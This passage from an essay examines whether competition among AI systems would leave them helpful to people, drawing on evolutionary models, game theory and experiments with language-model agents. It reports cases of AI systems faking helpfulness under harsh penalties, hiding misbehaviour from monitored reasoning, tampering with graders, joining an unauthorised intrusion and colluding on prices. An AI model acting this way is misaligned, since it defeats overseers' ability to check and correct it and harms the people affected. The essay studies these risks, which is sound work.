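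Rewards in normal times can do more than repairs. If people give a bonus worth 20 per cent of a copy's normal growth, and correctly decide which copies should get it 80 per cent of the time, helpful copies gain an average of 16 per cent and unhelpful ones 4 per cent. The difference of 12 per cent is more than the 10 per cent of growth a copy loses by helping, so selection favours lineages in which every copy helps.

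### How the advantage disappears

AI systems may learn to repair themselves. In the example, a copy uses a tenth of its resources to help people, who restore one copy after a failure. If putting that tenth into backups and repair robots would restore more than one copy, selection favours doing so, and help for people drops to zero at once. If self-repair takes no resources, help declines gradually, reaching zero once a lineage can restore about half as much as people can, or only a fifth as much if failures come once in fifty cycles. AI systems can therefore stop helping people long before they can manage entirely without them.

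The number of AI systems may also outgrow the number of people available to repair them. Suppose people can restore 1,000 copies after a failure, while a lineage can restore a tenth of its own copies unaided. With 1,000 copies in existence, selection favours a lineage in which about 40 per cent of copies help people. With 5,300 copies, each can expect so little human repair that none helps, even though technology has not improved and people are as careful as before. If the AI population can keep growing without human repairs, the loss of help is permanent.

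Finally, people may stop checking which AI systems deserve a repair, because their neighbours benefit from the checking without doing any of it. Lo and Zhao model this as competition between people who check and people who don't. If both benefit equally, the checkers have slightly fewer descendants and eventually die out. If the checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it to make AI systems respond.

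This is the least convincing of the three, because a city can pay inspectors out of taxes even if people have not inherited a preference for inspection. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complex than their two types. But taxpayers can also tire of paying for inspections when nothing has gone wrong for years, and that could happen much faster than a change in the population's inherited preferences.

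### Some help may not be enough

The amount of help that is best for an AI lineage may not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow, that self-directed activity makes it shrink, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common. In one of their cases, the share of copies that help settles at 20 per cent under selection, but people need a third. If the AI population can outgrow the human population without human help, the human population then declines towards zero, even though some systems keep helping.

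Population growth is a poor measure of how well people live, since birth rates have fallen in most countries that became rich. The feedback in this result is more useful. More people can do more repairs, which makes helping them more worthwhile, while a shrinking population loses its value to AI and shrinks faster. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, and people got onto the good path within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them. In one run where they did, AI systems suffered five failures in the first generation, compared with one in a run where they did not. The early failures held back the AI population while people were still gaining strength.

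In this model, AI systems that cannot repair themselves at all cannot drive people to extinction. As the human population falls, people make fewer repairs, and further failures shrink the AI population until the human population recovers. The result secures people's survival more than their quality of life, because this cycle could repeat.

### When penalties favour pretending

Judged by Mohseni's condition alone, a harsher penalty always looks safer. Lo and Zhao show why it can backfire when evaluators make mistakes. In their example, actually helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking help reduces it by 15 per cent, and escaping human control altogether reduces it by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one system in ten and never detect a good fake.

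| Growth that a system loses if judged unhelpful | Kept by openly unhelpful systems | Kept by helpful systems | Kept by fakes | Kept by escapers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 30% | 73% | 87% | 85% | 80% |
| 90% | 19% | 82% | 85% | 80% |

If the penalty is mild, being unhelpful remains the best strategy. If it is severe, faking helpfulness becomes the better choice, because evaluators misjudge some helpful systems and penalise them heavily. Only penalties between about 12 and 56 per cent favour systems that really help. This range would widen if evaluators made fewer mistakes or if faking were harder.

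Some evidence of this pattern has already appeared in training. Lo and Zhao cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped writing about it.

### Breeding for usefulness

In *The selfish machine?* (2025), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich criticised Hendrycks's selection argument. They replied that people with foresight select AI systems, which is closer to the domestication of dogs than to the natural selection of wolves. Developers and customers can favour docile systems, so they argue that even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish AI.

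Domestication can work quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes and let only the tamest reproduce. By the tenth generation, about 18 per cent of the pups were eager for human contact, and after four decades more than 70 per cent were. AI developers have more control than Belyaev had, because they can change a model directly and test it thousands of times before release.

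Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that living things have a drive to survive and compete because they must keep finding food and repairing themselves or die. A language model faces no such pressure. If its power fails, it stops until the data centre's staff restore the supply. Its goals come from users, who keep the systems that serve them well. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive, and worries more about chatbots that flatter people and confirm their delusions than about chatbots that try to rule.

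This account works well for a chatbot answering a question, but less well for AI agents that work for days towards a goal. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 joined an intrusion into another company, Hugging Face. Developers had trained those agents to be useful. A task and a reward that did not quite match what people wanted were enough to lead them to do harm, without the need for a survival instinct.

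Breeding also favours whatever the breeder wants. A guard dog is gentle with its owner and dangerous to strangers. The philosopher Carlsmith, answering a question after a 2025 talk, said that markets serve people's preferences in proportion to the money behind them. An AI that negotiates rents for a property company may be more useful to the company if it ignores the tenant's troubles. If the teacher has no money left, her preferences don't affect how AI is bred. Domestication is therefore a strong reply to the fear that AI will turn against its owners, but a much weaker reply to the fear that nobody will build AI for people who cannot pay.

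Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could become dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision. Dingoes, for example, descend from domestic dogs and have lived wild in Australia for more than 3,000 years. Lo and Zhao estimate how quickly the effects of breeding could fade once people stopped choosing which systems to copy. If helping reduces growth by 5 per cent, nobody rewards it, and AI systems go through fifty generations in one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful systems to selfish ones falls by about 92 per cent in that time.

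The decline is much slower if people keep favouring helpful systems. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of that case, at least 87 per cent of AI activity was still helpful after one human generation, and lineages typically took twelve or more generations to approach their final, lower level. People might mistake this slow decline for stability. The decline would take far fewer years if AI systems went through a generation every week.

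### When AI systems choose their successors

AI systems could also do the breeding themselves, a third possibility between human breeding and wild competition. They already do much of the work of improving AI. If they come to do nearly all of it, the next generation's values will depend on what the present generation wants and how well it can pass that on.

A caring AI would have good reason to pass on its care, since a successor that ignored people would undo its work. It would also have some advantages over an animal breeder, since it could copy its own weights exactly, test a candidate successor in millions of situations, and discard the candidate if anything looked wrong. But an exact copy is no more capable than the original, and building a more capable successor requires new training, which can change values.

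If each new generation of AI systems keeps 99 per cent of its predecessor's care for people, half of the original care is gone after 69 generations. This assumes that errors in passing on care always reduce it. The average would not drift this way if errors were as likely to add care as to remove it, or if each generation compared its successor with a fixed original instead of with itself.

A developer whose AI spends a month testing each successor for hidden changes may fall behind one whose AI spends a day. Carlsmith lists this among the ways that good values could be a handicap, because agents that do not mind what their successors value can skip the tests. An AI that did not care about people but wanted to preserve its own peculiar goal would also have to test its successors, so the advantage goes to systems that are indifferent to their successors' values.

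### Can good agents copy their rivals?

Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* distinguishes whether people can compete from whether their values can. A parent might hire a guard to protect a sleeping child, and the guard would do the work according to the parent's values. AI systems could likewise do all the work according to people's values, so the uncompetitiveness of human labour does not imply that caring for people is uncompetitive.

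He also thinks the argument in *Meditations on Moloch* treats two different problems as one. The fish farmers would all be better off if everyone used filters, so they could solve their problem with an agreement they all trusted. A rival that wins because of what it values is harder to deal with, since it may have no interest in any agreement.

The hopeful reply is that good agents can use the same strategies as their rivals. In the reinvestment example, the caring variant's share of the population shrinks because it gives away 5 per cent in every round. It could instead reinvest everything, keep its 99 per cent share, and give to people once the competition was over. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the *strategy-stealing assumption*. An agent that wants to make people happy and one that wants to make paperclips both need energy, chips and security first, and differ only in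 what they then do with them.

A caring AI can postpone giving people luxuries, but not what they need to survive. The teacher needs food and heating this winter, and a gift ninety rounds from now won't help her. The AI therefore can never fully copy an uncaring rival. This handicap is very small if keeping people alive takes only a thousandth of output, but it becomes serious if people must also have farmland and clean air that a rival could put to other uses.

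Carlsmith describes several other handicaps. A good agent may refuse to lie, steal or break a promise even when that would let it win. The most competitive way to organise production might involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent considers bad in themselves. Enemies can threaten the humans it cares about, whose bodies are fragile. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. An agent that takes time to consider whether its plan is right may lose to one that doesn't. Honesty can also attract allies and customers, so not every scruple is a disadvantage overall, but it would be surprising if none were.

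His hardest case is a rival that values only expansion, which he calls a locust. Suppose that burning most of a galaxy's resources would get a fleet to the next galaxy 1 per cent faster. A good agent and a paperclip maker would both want to avoid this, since each has a use for the galaxy, and they could agree to go slowly. The locust would have no reason to agree, so the good agent would have to burn the resources it wanted to save in order to keep up.

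Carlsmith admits that he chose the locust because it is the worst of all possible value systems, and that real competition might never produce it. He also notes that there may be no single ranking of competitors. A shark, for example, beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. However, he thinks selection pushes toward locust-like values, because agents that come to value growth for its own sake grow faster. He therefore believes that the best futures require some limits on competition, though the power needed to enforce them frightens him.

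### If defence is easier than attack

Caring systems do not need to outgrow their rivals if they can hold what they have. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent. Attacking across vast distances takes a lot of resources, so whoever settles a place first might be able to protect it with a small part of its own. On this estimate, ignoring locusts would reduce the future's value by perhaps a fifth.

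Good defence would also limit selection. In the reinvestment example, the uncaring variant overtakes the caring one only because growth continues for ninety rounds. If all the available land, energy and material had owners who could defend it after thirty rounds, the uncaring systems' share would stay at about 5 per cent. Fast early expansion by caring systems could therefore matter more than whether uncaring systems would overtake them if growth continued indefinitely.

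There are reasons to doubt that resources would be easy to defend. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the most efficient structures in space might be large and unable to dodge, so they would take a lot of resources to protect. A weapon that destroyed resources instead of capturing them would also let a small group ruin what everyone else had defended. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people are about such wars, given that none has ever been fought.

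The case is weaker still on Earth, where every AI system can reach the teacher within milliseconds and many share a power grid with her. Walls and missiles would not stop an uncaring company from outbidding her for electricity or persuading her to sign away her house. A caring system that already owned a power station would protect her better if it kept selling her electricity at a price she could afford. It could do so as long as nobody could force it to sell the station.

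## Will cooperation among AI systems include people?

The retired teacher might not need an AI system that cares about her if AI systems routinely deal honestly with everyone. Millidge gives the strongest reasons to expect this. He argues that competition itself produces cooperation, as well as values such as fairness and kindness.

### How competition can reward cooperation

If everybody fights alone, a few who join forces can beat each of the others. Their group will last only if it can handle members who take without giving anything back. Millidge thinks many human feelings help groups do this. Affection leads people to help those who may help them later, anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who gets too far ahead. Societies turn these feelings into ideas such as duty and justice, which they teach to children. Language models learn the same ideas because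 people have written so much about them. He expects societies of AI systems to face similar problems and perhaps find similar solutions.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how self-interest can be enough to produce cooperation. Suppose two traders each decide whether to deliver what they promised. If both deliver, each gets 30. If both cheat, each gets 17. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 37 and the other gets nothing. If they meet only once, each trader gets more by cheating, whatever the other does.

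Now suppose they may meet again, and that neither will ever again deliver to a trader who cheated. Cheating gains 7 once (37 instead of 30) but loses 13 in every later round (17 instead of 30). If the chance of another round is always p, the traders can expect p ÷ (1 − p) more rounds, so honesty pays when

13 × p ÷ (1 − p) > 7,

which is true if p is above 0.35. At 0.8, they can expect four more rounds, and a cheat gives up 52 to gain 7. At 0.2, a cheat gives up only about 3.

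Punishment for defecting does not have to be permanent. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, won both. Millidge favours a forgiving version, in which one mistake does not set off endless retaliation.

### When one side can do without the other

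Suppose one trader is an AI company and the other is a plumber who maintains its cooling pipes. If the company cheats him, he stops doing good work for it. In the example so far, the company then gets 17 a round. This payoff rises as repair robots improve.

| What the company gets per round without the plumber's cooperation | Loss per round after cheating | Chance of another round above which honesty pays |
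| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 13 | 35% |
| 25 | 5 | 58% |
| 28 | 2 | 78% |
| 29 | 1 | 88% |
| 30 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

The plumber still has every reason to be honest, since he has no other customer. Only the company has lost its reason.

The company might still treat the plumber honestly if other AI systems were watching. Suppose it can replace him completely, but cheating him might make one of its AI partners stop cooperating with it. With a 0.8 chance of another round, losing that partner would reduce the company's expected income by 52. Cheating the plumber gains the company only 7, so cheating would lower its expected income if the chance of losing the partner were more than about 13 per cent. Even a weak shared norm among AI systems could therefore protect people who have no leverage.

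As with the seizure of property, this protection fails if the partner does not see the plumber's case as relevant to its own. An angler deceives fish with a baited hook, but his friends still lend him money because they don't take this as a sign that he will deceive them.

### Millidge's conditions

Millidge lists six conditions under which cooperation of this kind evolves. AI systems could meet most of these conditions among themselves but not with people.

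| Condition | Among AI systems | Between people and AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roughly equal power | Likely while no system can dominate the rest | Fails for individuals; organised groups may have enough power while AI needs them |
| Gains from trade | Likely, unless their goals conflict | Shrink as AI systems learn to do without people |
| Cheating that others can detect and punish | Perhaps easier than among people | AI systems can watch people closely, but people struggle to check AI systems |
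| Memory and reputation | Long memories, though copies may confuse who did what | AI systems remember people's conduct better than people remember theirs |
| Communication | Fast, perhaps by exchanging internal states | Slow, but good enough for simple agreements |
| Limited computation | Uncertain | People meet it; AI systems may not |

Even equals can fail to gain from trade. Millidge imagines one AI system that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers. The two systems have less to offer each other than two people who each want many things at different times.

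AI systems may remember an offence sixty years later, when a person would have forgotten it. They may also expect to deal with one another for centuries, which makes a good reputation more valuable. A retired teacher might be a customer for only twenty more years. Her best hope is that AI systems judge one another by how they treat people in general, since they will still have other customers after she dies.

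Some AI systems may be able to cooperate even if they meet only once. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, describes programs that read each other's code before playing a single round. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and two such programs cooperate with each other. A person has no code to show and could not easily check an AI system's code for hidden intentions.

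The condition about computation is less obvious. Millidge thinks rules such as "do not steal" save people from working out each time whether a theft would be safe. An AI system with enough computing power might work it out every time. It would rarely steal from an equal, which could retaliate, but it might find that robbing the teacher was safe. AI systems could then keep cooperating with each other without anything people would recognise as honesty.

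### Replies to the talk

*Agents that cooperate only for advantage stop when the advantage ends.* A commenter on Millidge's talk distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's sake from being friendly because it is useful. Millidge had suggested that agents turn useful behaviour into general rules and then follow the rules without recalculating. The commenter replied that people drop such habits easily. A child learns to ask her parents for lifts, and stops asking once she can drive. If AI systems were fair to people only because fairness had once been useful to them, they could drop it just as quickly.

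This is a good objection to relying on useful habits, but AI systems may have more than habits of this kind. Developers train models to be considerate before they have any business interests. Nobody yet knows whether that training produces something closer to a friend's affection or to the child's habit, and the answer matters more than whether competition once rewarded kindness in people.

*A cooperative society of machines may leave people out.* The commenter who imagined machines with their own trust and play compared such a society to a world of corporations. Corporations usefully have reputations and keep contracts, but a world with only corporations would be dead. Someone else pointed out that AI systems that cooperate well could seem like a single agent to people, much as a town's residents must seem to a wild animal that wanders in.

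*People have cooperated with equals but treated other species badly.* By weight, livestock now make up about 60 per cent of the world's mammals and wild mammals only about 4 per cent. Much of the change came from people turning wild land into farmland, usually without wishing to harm the animals that lived there.

Some species that people exploited have recovered. Hunters had reduced the humpback whales of the south-western Atlantic to about 450 by the 1950s, and there are now about 25,000. Petroleum and vegetable oils replaced most uses of whale oil, and many people came to care about whales. The whales benefited from being useless to people, who no longer wanted their bodies and had little use for their part of the sea. The teacher is in a worse position than the whales if AI systems want the land under her house.

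In reply, Millidge agreed that competition does not always produce goodness, though it did in human evolution. He still thought cooperation might be a common outcome, but accepted that it "doesn't have to involve humans" or produce values that people consider good. This concession leaves a reasonable case that AI systems would have an orderly society, but the claim that people would belong to it needs other support.

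### Lasting partnerships between unequals

In biology, many partners with very unequal power have stayed together, but the weaker one often survives on harsh terms.

*Mitochondria.* Most genes of the bacteria that became mitochondria have since moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared. Human mitochondria keep 37 genes, while the nucleus has the genes for more than 1,000 of the proteins they use. Mitochondria have lasted, but they cannot live outside the cell, and the cell breaks down those that work badly.

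*Monocercomonoides*, an organism that lives in the guts of chinchillas, has lost its mitochondria. Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported in 2016 that they could find no trace of them. It can get its energy without mitochondria, but it still needed a way to assemble the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins require, which mitochondria usually help to make. Its ancestors acquired bacterial genes for doing this elsewhere in the cell.

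*Domesticated species.* Domestication has made some animals very numerous. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, but farmers kill most of those they raise for meat at about six weeks old, when they could live for years. Pet dogs live much better, because people enjoy their company. But owners decide which dogs breed, and their preference for flat faces has produced pugs that struggle to breathe. Animals kept only for their usefulness, such as most working horses, declined in number once machines took over their work.

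These cases fit Mohseni's two explanations for such partnerships, need and control over reproduction. If people survived because of such control, they would be the domesticated species. With a kind owner, they might pass the tests of survival and living standards, but they would have no say.

Some weaker partners keep more freedom. Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, including predators that could swallow them. The predators usually spare them because a live cleaner is worth more than a mouthful. The wrasse choose their own mates and homes. The biologist Redouan Bshary found that fish able to visit several cleaners get better service than fish with access to only one, as one would expect from the trading example. This is the most encouraging case for people, but the arrangement lasts only while the large fish have parasites they cannot remove themselves.

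### How cooperative AI agents are now

Today's language models often cooperate more than people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines (2026)*, which compares fifteen studies, reports one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent for people. A player does better by cheating in such a game, so the model's cooperation cannot have come from correctly calculating its own advantage.

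Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite findings that pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated about as much when another round was likely as when it was unlikely, and that GPT-4 did not respond to that chance either. AI agents may also fail to use the option to leave. In the simulated markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI sellers often kept trading at a loss when they could have earned more by doing nothing.

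These agents seem to cooperate because of their training. That is encouraging for people who have little to offer, because the agents may keep cooperating when it no longer benefits them. But their cooperation is poor evidence for Millidge's mechanism, and competition could remove it if agents that calculate better make more money. In work by Richard Willis and colleagues, language models wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the strategies then competed in a simulated population. According to the summary in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), the choice of model affected which strategies did well, and GPT-4o favoured aggressive ones more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

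Anwar and Georgalos also ran an experiment, using the payoffs from the trading example and a 0.8 chance of another round. Their 234 participants played against either GPT-5.2 or another person. Those facing the model cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds if they could not chat with it, and in 84 per cent if they could chat once before each series of rounds. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated at least as much with the model as others did with a person. The model nearly always began by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always cheated first.

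So people and AI can reach simple agreements in ordinary language. But the two sides had the same payoffs, and neither could replace the other. People also carried out only about half of their threats to punish a partner who cheated, which would be a weakness against an AI system that counted the threats they failed to carry out.

### What happens when one agent has more power

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests the condition of equal power more directly. Four copies of a model share a fund of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each copy can take up to $30 a round, and whatever remains then doubles, up to $120. The fund can last if the copies together take no more than half. It collapses if less than $12 remains.

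In some games, one copy is a boss, who chooses last after seeing what the others took. In others it is a king, who also chooses last but can take everything that remains. In the harshest version, the king tells the others how large the fund is and may lie. Borah ran each game five times per model. For four of the eleven models, the table shows how often the fund lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
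| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models and the three unequal games, the survival rate averaged 65 per cent lower than among equals. Ignorance of the rules does not explain this, since GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time in a separate test, yet took 96 per cent of what the others had left when it was king.

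These kings also served their own interests poorly, since they destroyed a fund that could have paid them for 12 rounds. A more capable king might keep the fund healthy and leave the other agents just enough. In the runs that lasted, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round, when they took a large share. The other agents could not talk, punish the king or form a coalition, so the experiment shows the effects of unequal power without the defences that Millidge relies on.

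Unequal stakes may have a similar effect. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents cooperated when they valued the outcome about equally, but switched abruptly to selfish play when their valuations differed greatly. If this holds more generally, a slow rise in AI's advantage over people could suddenly change how AI systems treat them.

### Whether AI agents favour their own kind

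Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and asked them to share out points. Giving more to one recipient always meant giving less to the other. The agents favoured their own group over another group of agents, but the favouritism disappeared when the instructions described the other group as human. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm about treating people well, which could extend to unaugmented humans.

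The evidence for solidarity among AI systems is mixed. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models gave in to a majority with the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time when the majority had no stated identity, and 17.4 per cent when it was identified as fellow AI systems rather than humans. In an older study of people, a comparable change of identity had a much larger effect, raising the rate from 32 to 58 per cent. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents cooperated less when they were told which model family the others belonged to. So far, AI systems do not automatically side with one another against people.

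### Bargaining through an agent

People may deal with AI systems mainly through their own agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried this with 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained without further instructions. In the version where the employees exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

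In two parallel versions of the experiment, a coin toss decided whether each person had a stronger model, Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

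People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice that they got worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with the stronger agent rated theirs 4.05. Anthropic used a small group of its own staff in a friendly market, so the amounts may not carry over to other settings. But the result makes it doubtful that people would know when to complain.

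Better agents could at least prevent the worst losses. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulated bargaining over supply contracts, the weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 22.4 per cent of cases, mid-range models in 0.6 per cent and the best models in none. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses giving everyone a basic agent, or letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. According to the paper, neither is likely to be easy, but personal agents could free people from the power of today's online platforms. A basic agent would help the teacher avoid bad contracts, but it could not get her a good one if nobody wanted what she was selling.

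### Cooperation at people's expense

AI systems can also cooperate in ways that harm people. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion had coordinated in ways nobody had authorised. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Sara Fish and colleagues in which AI agents that set prices for competing sellers kept prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

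Keeping prices high can be profitable when sellers compete repeatedly. Suppose two grocery agents each earn 30 a day by keeping prices high and 17 a day in a price war. Either could earn 37 for one day by undercutting the other, but it would lose more in the price war that followed than it had gained. The sellers are cooperating when they keep prices high, but the teacher who pays those prices is not a player in the game.

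A person's own AI shopping agent may not protect them. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, so buyers lost out even though the platforms and sellers had no agreement to do this.

According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), such collusion is harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience, because the less patient one gives more weight to today's profit than to tomorrow's price war. A variety of AI systems would therefore help the teacher by making cartels harder to sustain. But it could also weaken an agreement among AI systems to protect her, since the least patient would be the first to break it.

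## How well people would live in each outcome

Being needed gives others a reason to treat someone well, but it does not determine how well that individual lives. AI systems might leave people out of their cooperation and still provide for them, or they might need people badly and work them to exhaustion. In the 1890s, London's buses could not run without horses, yet the bus companies usually wore a horse out in about five years. Most horses in Britain today do nothing that anybody needs, and many live past twenty-five.

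### Four outcomes and a comparison

In the *needed and prosperous* outcome, a plumber still has customers, perhaps because the law requires a person to approve repairs. Thirty hours of work a week pays for a comfortable house, and plumbers can strike if the council treats them badly.

In the outcome where people are needed but can never rest, a plumber keeps his contracts only by answering calls at three in the morning, because another plumber will answer if he doesn't. His work may be worth a great deal to a data centre, but competition keeps his pay close to what he needs to live. As Mohseni points out, people can accept a bargain that leaves them worse off than they were before AI. Britain's Industrial Revolution was a milder case of workers gaining little from being needed. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840,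 while real wages rose by only 12 per cent.

In the *provided for* outcome, nobody needs the plumber, the retired teacher or the couple with two children, but they all have good housing, excellent medical care and several times today's average income. The money might come from a public dividend or, as with Hanson's retirees, from their own property.

In the *priced out* outcome, nobody needs unaugmented humans, and they can't afford enough land, energy or food. David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview that this could follow a long period of comfort. At first nearly everything becomes cheaper, and people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually some basic resource becomes scarce. The rest of society may then think it criminally decadent for a few people to occupy an acre that could support millions of digital minds. Duvenaud isn't certain this would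 happen, because keeping people alive might cost very little.

Suppose rent and energy take 5 per cent of a family's income. If the income grows by 10 per cent a year and the bills by 15, the bills still take less than half of it after 50 years, but all of it after 67. The family would feel richer for most of that time, so the share of its income spent on necessities would be a better warning than its standard of living.

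The comparison case is a singleton that protects people. It would provide for everyone, stop anyone from outbidding people for necessities, and prevent wars, but it would make all the important decisions itself.

In the table, 5 means about as good as ordinary life in a rich country before advanced AI, and 10 is the best possible. The scores are rough judgements, and readers may want to substitute their own.

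| Outcome | Survival | Income | Security | Say in the future | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needed and prosperous | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Needed but never able to rest | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Provided for | 8 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Priced out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Protective singleton, if its values are right | 9 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

People who can never rest score 4 for having a say because they could still strike, though they would have little time for politics. The scores for people who are provided for are the most open to dispute. Their purpose score depends on how well people live without work, and their security score depends on how far they can rely on whoever supports them.

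### Why the ranking depends on what makes a life good

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists count only pleasure and suffering. Desire theorists count whether people get what they want. Others think some things, such as achievement and control over one's own life, are good even for someone who would be just as happy without them.

We can get a crude sense of how much this matters by averaging survival, income and security into a comfort score, and how much say and purpose people have into an agency score.

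| Outcome | Comfort only | Comfort and agency equally | Agency only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needed and prosperous | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Protective singleton | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Life before advanced AI | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Provided for | 7.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Needed but never able to rest | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Priced out | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Being provided for is better than life before AI only if agency counts for less than about 44 per cent of the total. On the extreme view that only agency matters, even endless work is better than comfort without influence, a conclusion few people would accept. A desire theorist could reach different answers for different people, since the teacher may want only her garden and her friends, while her neighbour on the council wants to run the city.

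The best-known argument against counting only pleasure is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine could make you believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in because they want to do these things, not just feel that they are doing them. When Dan Weijers put the choice to students, 84 per cent refused.

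Part of this refusal may come from attachment to the life people already have. Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine they were already in such a machine, and asked whether they would like to leave. Of those told nothing about their real life outside, 46 per cent chose to stay. He asked only a few dozen students, but his result differs greatly from Weijers's.

The experience machine is also a weaker argument against being provided for than it may appear, because the teacher's friends and garden are real. She lacks only the power to make much difference to the wider world, and most people have little of that now.

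In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers a more extreme "post-instrumental" world, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review with the same title, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two problems. "Shallow redundancy" is the loss of jobs, which Bostrom thinks people could handle by developing a culture of art, sport, conversation and other rewarding leisure. "Deep redundancy" would remove the reasons for effort in private life too. People would not need to exercise or study, because tiny robots could keep a sleeping body fit and AI could edit new skills into a brain.

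Unaugmented people would escape some of this. If the teacher refuses brain editing, she would still have to practise to play the piano. But she would also miss some of the compensations Bostrom describes, since he expects enhanced minds to enjoy much more intense pleasure and beauty.

Bostrom also suggests that AI could design challenges that give people what he calls artificial purpose. One objection comes from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must produce something of value. Bostrom replies that people might find meaning in loving and appreciating what is good, even if they no longer produce it. Metz's condition may also be easier to meet than it looks. For example, a child comforted by his grandmother gets something that a better-informed machine could not give him, because he wanted her in particular to comfort him.

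Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh rich experiences against lost meaning. This is a serious gap, because the weighting determines whether a life of being provided for would be better or worse than life today.

John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), welcomes the end of paid work, which he thinks is bad for most people. He worries more about automating everything else, because if AI makes the scientific discoveries and solves the social problems, people's efforts no longer bring about the good things in their world. He considers merging people with machines as one remedy, but unaugmented people have by definition refused that. He prefers a life of games, crafts and invented worlds. Marathon runners choose to run a distance they could cover by taxi, which suggests that an achievement need not be useful.

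This is a good answer to the loss of purpose, but it doesn't address people's loss of influence over decisions that affect them. For example, the world's best chess player still couldn't overrule the systems that run the water supply.

### What happens to people who stop working

Unemployment takes away both income and a role. About 34 per cent of unemployed people have psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of people in work, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Factors associated with differences in perceived health among German long-term unemployed*. Some of this difference arises because poor mental health makes it harder to find or keep a job. *Mental health affects future employment as job loss affects mental health* (Olesen, Butterworth and colleagues, 2013) found effects in both directions among working-age Australians.

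Factory closures give better evidence of the effects of job loss itself, because healthy workers lose their jobs along with unhealthy ones. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a Danish study in which job loss raised mortality by 79 per cent in the year of the closure. Mortality was still 11 per cent higher twenty years later, despite Denmark's generous welfare state.

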